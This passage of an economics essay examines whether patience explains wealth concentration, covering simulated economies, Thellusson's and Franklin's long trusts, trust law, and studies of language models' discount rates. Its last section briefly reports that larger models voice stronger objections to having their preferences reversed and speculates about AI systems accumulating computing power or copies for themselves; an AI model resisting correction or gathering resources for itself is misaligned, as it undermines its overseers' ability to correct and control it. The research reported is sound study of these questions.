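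The link between patience and wealth is therefore well established, but its cause is not, because researchers cannot assign patience at random and can control only for influences they have measured. Only 13% of those invited took part, although reweighting the sample to resemble the wider population changed the results little.

The experiment ranks people by patience but doesn't measure the discount rates they use when they save. Participants' choices implied average discount rates of 39% to 51% a year, and a person whose rate was fifty points higher than another's had only about 40,000 kroner less. If those rates governed saving, and the two people started with equal fortunes, the Ramsey rule with a curvature of 1 would make the more patient person's fortune about 150 times the other's in ten years. Epper and colleagues accept that small-stakes experiments produce rates that are much too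 high, and use only the ranking.

Comparisons between countries give weaker evidence. The Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues described in 2018, covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. Patience varied more within countries than between them, and within countries it was correlated with saving. Selection depends on differences between people who can own the same assets, so the variation within countries matters more. A national average may reflect circumstances, because someone who expects inflation or theft to erode savings has good reason to prefer money now. Secure property can make a country rich and also make its people look patient.

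### What simulated economies need

Researchers can use a simulated economy to estimate how large a difference in patience would produce the actual wealth gaps. In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, Krusell and Smith (1998) first simulated households that had the same discount factor and differed only in their luck at finding and keeping work. Wealth in that economy was far more equal than in the American data they used. The richest 1% owned about 3% of the wealth, compared with about 30% in the data, and the Gini coefficient was 0.25, compared with 0.79.

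In the next version of the model, each household has one of three discount factors, 0.9858, 0.9894 or 0.9930 a quarter, which correspond to discount rates of about 5.7%, 4.3% and 2.8% a year. At any time, 80% of households have the middle value. A household with the highest or lowest value keeps it for 50 years on average, roughly a generation. In this version, the richest 1% own about 24% of the wealth, and the Gini coefficient is 0.82. No family ends up owning everything, because every patient family eventually becomes less patient.

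Small differences in patience may not explain most wealth inequality, despite Krusell and Smith's results. Hendricks (2005), in *How Important Is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?*, tested the idea in a model where people grow old, retire and suffer long-lasting falls in earnings. Setting his three discount factors 0.3% apart hardly changed the Gini coefficient, but his model runs in years and Krusell and Smith's in quarters, so these gaps were only about a fifth as large as theirs. A more informative test, with gaps of 3% a year, about twice theirs, raised the Gini coefficient by 0.01 or 0.02 when parents did not care about leaving money to their children, and by 0.08 when they did.

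The two models differ because households in Krusell and Smith's economy have little reason to save except patience. Their spells of unemployment are short and they never retire. In Hendricks's model, impatient people also save for bad years and old age, which narrows the wealth gap between them and the patient. When he removed retirement and most of the earnings risk from the version with altruistic parents, even differences in patience of 0.3% raised the Gini coefficient from 0.38 to 0.61.

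Hendricks then estimated how much people differ in patience, instead of assuming it. Patient people enter retirement with more savings, so differences in patience should keep wealth unequal among older people. In American survey data, the Gini coefficient for wealth within an age group falls from 0.87 at 25 to 0.65 at 60. When everyone in the model is equally patient, the coefficient is lower than in the data from middle age onwards. He chose the mix of discount factors that most closely matched how the coefficient changes with age in the survey.

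| Model | Gini coefficient if all are equally patient | Gini coefficient if patience differs |
|---|---|---|
| Krusell and Smith | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Hendricks, gaps of 0.3%, altruistic parents | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hendricks, gaps of 3%, selfish parents | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Hendricks, gaps of 3%, altruistic parents | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Hendricks, estimated differences, selfish parents | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Hendricks, estimated differences, altruistic parents | 0.70 | 0.82 |

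The survey that Hendricks used has too few very rich households, and its overall Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.75. In the final version of his paper, Hendricks (2007) estimated that differences in patience add about 0.07 to the Gini coefficient and about four percentage points to the share of wealth held by the richest 1%. That share was still more than ten points below the share in the data.

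In the working paper, the effect of differences in patience on the wealth of the richest households depends on whether patience runs in families. If parents care about their children as much as themselves and each child has a 90% chance of inheriting its parent's discount factor, differences in patience raise the richest 1%'s share of wealth by 29 percentage points. With selfish parents the rise is 3 points, because their heirs start with little. A family can build a very large fortune only if several generations in a row are patient and each leaves most of its money to the next. Hendricks knew of no reliable evidence on how strongly children inherit their parents' patience, and found that a high chance of inheriting it makes the model's wealth too unequal and too persistent across generations.

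Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues (2017), in *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume*, are more favourable to patience. They also model household incomes realistically, and find that modest differences in preferences or beliefs are enough to match American wealth inequality. Differences that look modest can still be very large for the selection argument. Quarterly discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, for example, correspond to yearly discount rates of about 8% and 4%. The result also doesn't single out patience, since differences in beliefs can have the same effect, as they can in Yan's index.

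### Why patience alone cannot explain the very rich

Near the top, wealth is distributed more unequally than income. About 30 times fewer people are above a wealth threshold when it is raised tenfold, compared with roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer for an income threshold. Economists measure this with the Pareto exponent, which is lower when inequality is more extreme. It is about 1.5 for wealth and 2 to 3 for income.

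Stachurski and Toda (2019) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* that a large class of models cannot explain why the top of the wealth distribution is more extreme than the top of the income distribution. In these models, households live forever, earn a riskless return on their savings and have constant discount factors, which may differ between households.

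When wages are uncertain, the interest rate must be below every household's discount rate. If it were as high as the most patient household's discount rate, that household would want to maintain its consumption and also save for bad years, so its wealth and consumption would grow beyond what the economy could supply. By the Ramsey rule, the fortune of a household so rich that its wages hardly matter then shrinks by a roughly constant percentage a year. With a discount rate of 4%, an interest rate of 3% and a curvature of 1, the fortune shrinks by about 1% a year, and half of any windfall is gone after about 70 years. Only a run of very high wages can make a household extremely rich, so the largest fortunes reflect the largest incomes.

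Dropping any of the three conditions can remove this limit, because some fortunes can then grow by a constant percentage for long periods. Krusell and Smith's changing discount factors remove it, but Stachurski and Toda warn that the resulting exponent is highly sensitive to how a model sets those factors. Varying returns also remove it. In 2011, Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu studied an economy in which people die, leave money to their children and earn uncertain returns. They found that luck with capital income, not wages, determines the shape of the top of the wealth distribution.

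Death can also remove the limit, if people differ in patience. Stachurski and Toda worked out an example with no luck in either wages or returns, in which households die at random and new ones replace them. If all have the same discount factor, nobody's fortune grows. If discount factors differ, the interest rate settles above the discount rate of the most patient, and the Pareto exponent for wealth is

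yearly death rate / yearly growth of the patient households' fortunes

With a death rate of 2% and growth of 1.35%, the exponent is 1.5, as in the data. Differences in patience could therefore produce the observed top of the distribution without any luck. But lucky returns could also produce it without differences in patience, so we cannot tell the two explanations apart from the shape of the distribution. Stachurski and Toda leave the question to empirical work.

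### How long selection takes

Suppose one owner starts with 1% of all wealth and everyone else is equally patient but less so than this owner. The return is fixed, and nobody earns wages. To own half, the patient owner must raise the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's from 1:99 to 1:1, a 99-fold increase. The ratio grows continuously at the gap in discount rates divided by the curvature γ, so this takes

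γ × ln 99 / gap ≈ 4.6 × γ / gap

years. Going from half to 99% requires another 99-fold increase, which takes as long again.

| Gap in discount rates | Years to own half, γ = 1 | Years to own 99%, γ = 1 | Years to own half, γ = 2 | Years to own 99%, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 920 | 1,840 | 1,840 | 3,680 |
| 1 point | 460 | 920 | 920 | 1,840 |
| 2 points | 230 | 460 | 460 | 920 |
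| 4 points | 115 | 230 | 230 | 460 |

A starting share of 1% is generous for a single household. If one household among ten million equally rich ones had a discount rate one point below the others', it would need about 1,600 years to own half of all wealth, assuming a curvature of 1. The most patient households in Krusell and Smith's model have a discount rate about 1.5 points below the typical one. With that gap, a household that began with 1% would need a little over 300 years, six times as long as a household stays that patient in their model.

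Selection can work much faster at the bottom of the distribution, where people can fall back on wages. The impatient household in the earlier two-household example spent all its capital in under 19 years. Differences in patience can therefore leave some people with savings and others with none within a single lifetime, while selection among large owners takes centuries.

During those centuries, luck also changes who is ahead. Suppose two owners differ by one point in patience, and one of them has everything in a family firm whose yearly return varies by about 20 percentage points. After 25 years, the difference in patience changes the ratio of their fortunes by a factor of about 1.3, while luck typically changes it by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. Patience matters as much as luck only after about 400 years. If both owners spread their money widely, so that their relative return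 varies by only 5 points a year, patience matters as much as luck after about 25 years. Patience should therefore be easier to see among large diversified funds than among founders of companies.

Wealth inequality in Denmark was fairly stable over the 35 years of records that Epper and colleagues describe. This is weak evidence against selection, since a one-point gap would change relative fortunes by only about 40% in that time. Their figures on parents are stronger evidence against it. The richest third of parents ranked on average about 67 percentiles above the poorest third, but their children ranked only 15 percentiles apart at about age 40, less than a quarter of the parents' gap. The children's gap may widen when they inherit, since many of the parents were still alive. These figures also describe ordinary families, and the largest fortunes may last longer.

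A fortune that takes 460 years to reach half of all wealth must pass through about fifteen generations. If each heir has a 90% chance of inheriting the parent's patience, the chance that all fifteen do is about one in five. If each has a 50% chance, that figure is about one in 33,000.

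## Whether an owner can stay patient for centuries

The theorems about patient owners assume that an owner's discount rate never changes, and even a clearly more patient owner would take centuries to acquire half of all wealth. Sceptics doubt that any fortune can last that long, because sooner or later an heir spends it or a government breaks it up. Trammell and Patel agree that heirs have periodically "splurged" family fortunes, but they expect the rich to get better at preventing this through trusts and other devices that bind their successors. Both these devices and laws against them have a long history.

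### How closely children resemble their parents

Children of patient parents tend to be patient. *Parenting values and the intergenerational transmission of time preferences* (Brenøe and Epper, 2022) combined surveys with official records on Danish families and found that parents pass on their patience to a substantial degree. According to the University of Copenhagen (2022), the link appears even when parent and child are measured four decades apart, and it is as strong for children in midlife as for teenagers. *Economic preferences across generations and family clusters* (Chowdhury, Sutter and Zimmermann, 2022) found that children's patience was correlated with that of both their mothers and their fathers in 542 families in rural Bangladesh. *Intergenerational transfer of time and risk preferences*, which uses an Australian household survey, reports that the link is strongest for long planning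 horizons, which matter most for selection.

Brenøe and Epper found that permissive parents and those who are strict without warmth pass their patience on to their children, while parents who combine firm control with warmth do not. A patient family could therefore stop being patient because its parents were both firm and warm.

*The Intergenerational Transmission of Time Preferences*, a master's thesis by Kampel (2026), finds a real but weak link between parents' patience and their children's. If a mother's patience score is one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), her child's is 0.07 standard deviations higher on average. The figure for fathers is 0.085. If both parents were one standard deviation above average and the two effects added up in full, their child would be about 0.16 standard deviations above average. If that child married someone just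 as patient, the grandchildren would be only about 0.02 above average.

These figures are probably too low, because a few survey answers are an imperfect measure of patience. If half the variation in the scores were noise, the true link would be twice as strong, but most of the family's advantage would still disappear within two generations.

### Patient and impatient heirs

A simple example illustrates the effect on wealth. As before, owners have a discount rate of either 2% or 4%, a curvature of 1, and a fixed return of 5%. Each owner leaves everything to one heir after 25 years, and each heir has a fixed chance of being the opposite type. If a patient and an impatient owner start with equal fortunes, the patient owner leaves 1.63 times as much.

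Across thousands of such families, patient owners gain on the others during their lives, but at each inheritance some of their money goes to impatient heirs. Some impatient owners also leave money to patient heirs, but less money moves in that direction because patient owners are richer. Eventually the gains and losses balance, and the patient owners' share of wealth stops rising.

| Chance that an heir is the opposite type | Long-run share of wealth held by patient owners, just after an inheritance |
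|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 42% | 52% |

The last row corresponds to a parent-child correlation of 0.16, in line with Kampel's figures. Doubling the correlation to allow for noise raises the share only to about 55%. The 10% row corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, far higher than these studies suggest. Changing discount factors also keep wealth from concentrating completely in Krusell and Smith's model.

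Switching limits the combined wealth share of patient owners, but luck will give some families patient heirs more often than others. If people also earn wages, a family that has spent everything can start building wealth again when it next has a patient heir. Without wages, the luckiest families would keep getting richer relative to the rest, and a few could end up with most of the wealth even though no family was reliably patient.

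### Peter Thellusson's will

An owner who doesn't trust his heirs can try to keep the money from them. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes how Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, did this in his will. He died in 1797 with a fortune of about £800,000, provided for his widow and children, and left the remaining £600,000 or so in a trust. The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until every one of his sons, and every grandson born or conceived in his lifetime, had died. They would then divide the estate among the eldest male descendants of his three sons, so nobody alive when he died could receive any of it.

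According to a court report of the time, the fortune would exceed £19 million at 5% interest if the last of these people lived another 70 years. Thellusson's family sued within nine months. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will unkind but found it legal, and the House of Lords upheld it on appeal in 1805.

By then Loughborough had taken the matter to Parliament. He said that several lawyers had instructions to draw up similar wills, and Lord Hawkesbury warned in debate that such masses of property would endanger the state. The Accumulations Act 1800 passed by 50 votes to 3. It let a trust accumulate income only for the life of the person who set it up, for 21 years after that person's death, or until an heir came of age. At 5%, money grows less than threefold in 21 years, compared with thirtyfold in 70.

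The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, which continued until the last of the nine people died in 1856. Growing at 5% a year, it should have been worth nearly £11 million by then, but it was worth little more than half a million, less than at the start. Disputes had kept it in the Court of Chancery for decades, at a total cost of about £150,000. A speaker in Parliament complained in 1833 that motions in the matter came up "term after term", according to Hansard.

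The historian G. W. Keeton blamed the family and its lawyers, but legal fees cannot explain the whole shortfall. Lord Brougham, who later became Lord Chancellor, put the estate's income at nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, a return of about 3.3%, not 5%. Even if the trust had paid the entire legal bill on the first day and reinvested everything else at that rate, it would have reached about £3 million. Poor management, falling returns or payments to other people must explain the rest.

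### Benjamin Franklin's two funds

In 1785, a French mathematician published a parody of Benjamin Franklin in which a man leaves a small sum to collect interest for 500 years. According to a newspaper column by DeLeon (1993), Franklin thanked the author for the idea and tried it himself. In a 1789 codicil, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia (*Franklin's Will*). The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship, and then lend out the repayments.

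He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. He wanted each city to spend £100,000 of that on public works and go on lending the rest, which he projected would grow to £4,061,000 after another century. The city and state would then divide that sum. He admitted that he might have flattered himself "with a vain fancy". The table converts his projections at the exchange rate of the time, about $4.44 to the pound.

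| | Franklin's projection | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first century | $582,000 | $391,000 | $172,350 (in 1907) |
| After the second century | $18 million | $4.5 to $5 million | about $2.3 million |

Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, put the combined value of the two funds at $6.5 million in 1991, less than a fifth of the $36 million Franklin had forecast.

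Small shortfalls in yearly growth account for much of this. Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year in its first century instead of the 5% Franklin had hoped for, which left it a third short. Philadelphia's grew by only about 3.2% a year up to 1907. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*, about $133,000 of it then went to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. If nothing else went in or out, the remaining $39,000 grew by about 5% a year until 1990, so Philadelphia's fund ended up small mainly because so little was left after the payment to the institute.

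Franklin had not allowed for a single default, as Smith points out in *Follow the Money*, a review of Michael Meyer's book on the bequests. Nor had he set aside money for running the funds, according to *The Unusual Codicil in Benjamin Franklin's Will*, Pollock's interview with Meyer. Apprenticeships became rare, and borrowers could find cheaper loans elsewhere. In 1827, the manager of Boston's fund moved much of it into an insurance company that paid interest, and Boston's fund stayed ahead of Philadelphia's from then on. In 1838, Philadelphia's treasurer bought shares in the city gasworks, which slowed the fund's growth and made it a tool of patronage.

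Yenawine told DeLeon that Philadelphia's lending to individuals was closer to what Franklin wanted. Boston's managers made more money by neglecting the purpose of the gift. So a founder can create a patient owner and still lose control of its purpose. Philadelphia came close to a different kind of loss in 1990, when its mayor suggested spending the fund on a party with Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A court later directed most of it to training for high-school graduates.

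### Laws against long-lived owners

English kings restricted patient owners long before Thellusson. Medieval lords collected payments when a tenant died or left an heir under age. A monastery did neither, so lords lost those payments when land was given to one. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain forbade such gifts in 1279, and later donors needed a royal licence. "Mortmain" means "dead hand", and lawyers still use the phrase for dead owners' control over their property.

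From the late seventeenth century, English judges developed the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long an owner can leave it uncertain who will inherit. The uncertainty must end no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift is made. Thellusson stayed within this limit by tying his trust to nine lives. Parliament responded by setting a much shorter limit on accumulation.

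An entail, or fee tail, fixed the order in which heirs would inherit land and prevented any of them from selling it. An impatient heir therefore had to keep the land but could still spend all the rent, so the fortune survived without growing. Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago. In Scotland, an Act of 1848 also stopped landowners from getting the same result by leaving land to a long series of heirs who could each use it only for life.

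Lawmakers feared that great estates would give their owners too much power, and that living relatives would suffer for the sake of people not yet born. In 1752, a Scottish court struck down a plan to lock up an estate's rents for 60 years, because the heirs might starve in the meantime. The Scottish Law Commission thinks the fear of great estates is out of date, but still worries about dead owners controlling property, because they cannot adapt to new circumstances. It proposed letting courts change a private trust after 25 years if circumstances had changed materially.

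American charitable foundations may last for ever, but must generally spend at least 5% of their assets a year. Congress introduced a minimum in 1969, partly because donors received tax relief at once while the charities could wait indefinitely to use the money. At a curvature of 1, the rule makes every foundation act at least as impatiently as an owner with a discount rate of 5%. Trammell and Patel, who suggest a similar minimum for individuals, say that foundations can largely get around the rule and that trusts generally face no such minimum.

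### The return of the very long trust

Governments have since removed many of the limits on family trusts. Manitoba abolished its restrictions in 1983, followed by Jersey, Guernsey and Ireland. In 2009, England and Wales dropped the limit on accumulation for private trusts and allowed them to last 125 years. Several American states allow trusts to last longer, including Florida, where new trusts can last 1,000 years, and South Dakota, which sets no limit.

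The Scottish Law Commission says the American states acted mainly because federal tax law favours perpetual trusts. The top rate of federal estate tax is 40%, and a family that pays it once every 25 years loses about two percentage points of growth a year. Avoiding the tax raises a trust's growth as much as a discount rate two points lower would, if its curvature is 1. In 2026 each person can place up to $15 million in such a trust free of tax, and the law does not limit how much that sum can grow. A trust that started with $15 million, earned 5% a year after tax and paid nothing out would hold nearly $2 billion after a century.

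### Whether the laws were needed

The laws might be evidence that patient owners were a real threat. Parliament acted within three years of Thellusson's death, and Loughborough's report of similar wills suggests that others would have copied him. On this view, few fortunes have kept growing for centuries because governments stopped them, and more should appear in a country that relaxes its rules.

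The law did not stop Thellusson's own trust, but the trust failed to grow, and the £19 million that alarmed Parliament was only a calculation. Franklin's funds had no heirs to spend them and had courts to protect them, but they still fell far short of his projections. South Africa limits successive life interests but has never had a rule against perpetuities or a rule restricting accumulation, and the Scottish Law Commission sees no sign that the country has suffered as a result.

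The second reading explains these cases better, but it does not show that every patient owner would fail. Compared with Franklin's 5%, Boston lost about 0.4 points of growth a year in its first century, and Philadelphia lost about 1.8 points a year up to 1907. An owner whose discount rate was one point below its rivals' would still have outgrown rivals with no losses if it had lost as much as Boston, but not if it had lost as much as Philadelphia. A few well-run trusts might therefore have succeeded if the law had let them accumulate for long enough.

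Taxes can cost as much as the managers of Franklin's Philadelphia fund did, but governments choose to impose them. If estate taxes would have stopped patient owners even without any rule on trusts, that supports the view that governments stop them. American states now offer trusts a way around that tax, but most of these trusts are less than forty years old, so it is too early to tell whether their trustees will do better over two centuries than the managers of Franklin's funds did.

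## Whether present AI systems have stable discount rates

Exact copying can preserve a program's patience only if the program has a stable discount rate, and selection can act on that rate only if other programs have different ones. Researchers have looked for such rates in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with conflicting results. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger models have increasingly coherent values, including a regular way of weighing money now against money later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) that the answers of the small models they examined most closely did not reflect any stable preference.

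### Turning choices into a discount rate

Researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, looking for the later sum at which its answer switches. A model that switches from $1,000 now to $1,050 in a year discounts money at about 5% a year. Repeating this for several delays gives a curve showing how much a dollar is worth to the model at each delay.

If the discount rate is constant, the curve is exponential, and each further year of delay cuts the value by the same percentage. People's answers usually fit a hyperbolic curve better. On that curve, a sum x that arrives after a delay d is worth

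x / (1 + kd)

where a higher k means more impatience. The implied discount rate is k/(1 + kd), which falls as the delay grows. Suppose k is 0.2 a day. The agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which is worth only about $92 to it. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because both are far away and the additional day hardly matters. A month later it will change its mind and take the $100. An owner like this can sincerely plan to save and never do it, which the theorems about patient owners rule out by assuming a constant rate.

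Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. Across the models they tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as capability increased. They infer that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the curve, because a hyperbolic discounter with a large discount parameter is very impatient. They also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so their results can't be used to estimate how common stable discount rates are.

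### Early models and recent ones

The first estimates were extremely high. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh used GPT's choices to estimate its yearly discount rate in different languages. The rate was 172% to 195% in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and 195% to 221% in languages that mark it strongly. At 200%, a dollar a year from now is worth 33 cents today. *LLM economicus?* (2024), by Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo, tested several models with sums of up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years, and reports that every model discounted the future more steeply than people do.

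More recent commercial models look far more patient. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025; updated February 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model had to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The study asked every question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. The discount rate that best matched a model's choices ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reliability score, which would be 1 if a single rate explained every choice, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models.

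The one-year offers stopped at $120, so a model with a discount rate of 200% would have taken the $100 every time, and none of the models did. The early and recent studies used different questions as well as different models, so better models may not explain the whole change.

Fish and colleagues also estimated a separate rate for each delay.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
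| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview have their highest discount rates at one month, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. GPT-5's rate is nearly constant, even though it is newer and more capable than GPT-4o. This goes against the trend towards hyperbolic discounting that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

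Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates may reflect the hassle of waiting for a payment. A fixed cost of 50 cents for any delay, added to a constant rate of 6%, would give about 12% at one month, 7% at six months, 6.5% at one year and 6.1% at five years, which is close to GPT-4o's figures. When Gemini once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, it gave similar reasons, including that the payer might default and that $5 was not worth the trouble of keeping track. These are reasons to take the money early even for someone who doesn't discount the future.

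As Ramsey pointed out, people with access to the same market discount money at the market rate, however patient they are. Fourteen of the sixteen models had rates between 3.8% and 7.5%, much like ordinary returns on savings and investments. The models may have been giving users sensible financial advice, in which case the test measured what they had learned about interest rates rather than their patience.

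### How easily the answers change

Small changes of wording had little effect on the models that Fish and colleagues tested. They asked six models the same questions, giving the user 36 different names. Differences between the models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in discount rates, and the names for almost none. But a direct instruction had a large effect. When the question specified the interest rate the user wanted to apply, the 15 models tested this way chose accordingly 94% to 100% of the time.

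Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a set of 27 choices that psychologists use with people. The discount rate, k, was 0.0025 a day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the larger Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model, while people average about 0.013. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after 77 days for people, 400 days for Qwen3-4B and 625 days for the other models.

They then varied the delayed sum in each of the 27 questions, up to twenty times the immediate one, to find where the answer switched. Qwen3-4B's average k rose to 0.076, about thirty times its questionnaire figure and six times the human figure. Qwen3-8B gave a switching point in only 8 of the 27 questions.

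Telling the models to write out their reasoning did not make them consistent. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing the "immediate access". When the researchers asked it to answer as a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but was willing to wait for $925, with almost the same reasoning for both answers. Real heroin patients discount the future about twice as steeply as other people. Qwen3-8B, playing the same role, often became more patient, and once chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, to practise impulse control.

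Larger models did better, but not uniformly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 55% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when it was the second option and 17% when it was the first.

Even the steadier models gave answers that are hard to reconcile with the rates in *EconEvals*. Choosing $20,000 in six months over $100,000 in ten years implies a discount rate above about 17% a year. GPT-5.4 made that choice in more than a third of cases, although Fish and colleagues had measured its predecessor GPT-5 at about 5%. It did respond to the size of the reward, and always waited for $300,000 or more. Changing only how the situation was described, for example from a personal decision to a committee's,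 moved some models' answers by more than 20 percentage points.

In another version of the test, the models had to achieve their aim within one to five years, so only the six-month payment would arrive in time. Several large commercial models chose it 95% to 100% of the time. The newer version of Qwen3-4B that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely chose the late payment about half the time, because it mostly picked whichever option was presented first.

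Other studies find similar weaknesses. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to choose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones of about $25, $55 and $85. Most models did not become steadily more likely to wait as the reward for waiting rose. The link between reward and waiting was among the weakest in some small models, including Qwen3-4B. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far prompts emphasising the future or the present could shift a model's choices. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future, but adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. The models that handled the task correctly also favoured the future when deciding as an AI.

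Researchers can also change a model's answers without changing the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of their Qwen model as it processed a question, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger changes made the model's text worse.

The findings differ partly because researchers tested different models. Fish and colleagues used large commercial models, all of which had reliability scores well above the 0.5 or so expected of a model that merely followed the order of the options. The wildest answers came from models with four to eight billion parameters. But the order effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that even a capable model can lack a stable answer when the sums are larger and the delays longer.

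### Differences between models and their successors

Selection for patience requires discount rates that differ between systems and stay stable within each one. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' preferences over 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and found that larger models had more similar preferences. They suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping data. If discount rates converged in the same way, selection would have little effect. They have not converged yet, since GPT-5 mini's rate is 3.8% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's is 11.3%, though the two models were released only about three months apart.

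Those differences do not reliably carry over from one version of a model to the next. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 5.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, five months later, had 11.3%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models fell from 11.4% in version 3.5 to 6.9% in version 4. Copies of a single version share the same rate, but developers replace versions within months or a few years, while selection among large owners takes decades or centuries. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models express stronger objections to having their preferences reversed, which could make differences last longer if models ever acted on those objections. They stress that their results do not show present models resisting such changes.

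### From answers to a policy of saving

Suppose GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed equal funds, earned the same return and had a curvature of 1. If the rates in *EconEvals* governed their saving, GPT-5 mini's fund would be about 45 times as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's after 50 years. But Fish and colleagues say it is an open question whether these rates carry over to other settings, and they asked the models to choose for a user, not for themselves.

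None of the questionnaire studies gave a model a fund and recorded how much it reinvested. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' stated preferences predict their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence of consistency, but both measures are answers to questions.

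*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) is a closer test. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one treat at once or more if they waited. Several AI agents decide minute by minute whether to keep waiting, so the test can reveal an agent that plans to wait and then gives in, as a hyperbolic discounter would. But waiting a few minutes for a reward is much simpler than reinvesting a growing fund for years, which also requires handling losses, new opportunities and changing returns.

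Epper and colleagues compared Danes' choices with records of their wealth. Researchers could run a similar check on AI systems by giving several models identical funds, letting each divide its returns between spending and reinvestment over hundreds of steps, and seeing whether the models that looked patient in the questionnaire saved more. They would first have to decide what the models could spend the money on, because a model with no use for money has no reason to withdraw any, even if its answers look impatient.

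Nearly all the questions so far have been about money. An AI system that accumulated resources for itself might care more about computing power or the number of its copies, and its answers about dollars may not predict how it would discount future amounts of either.
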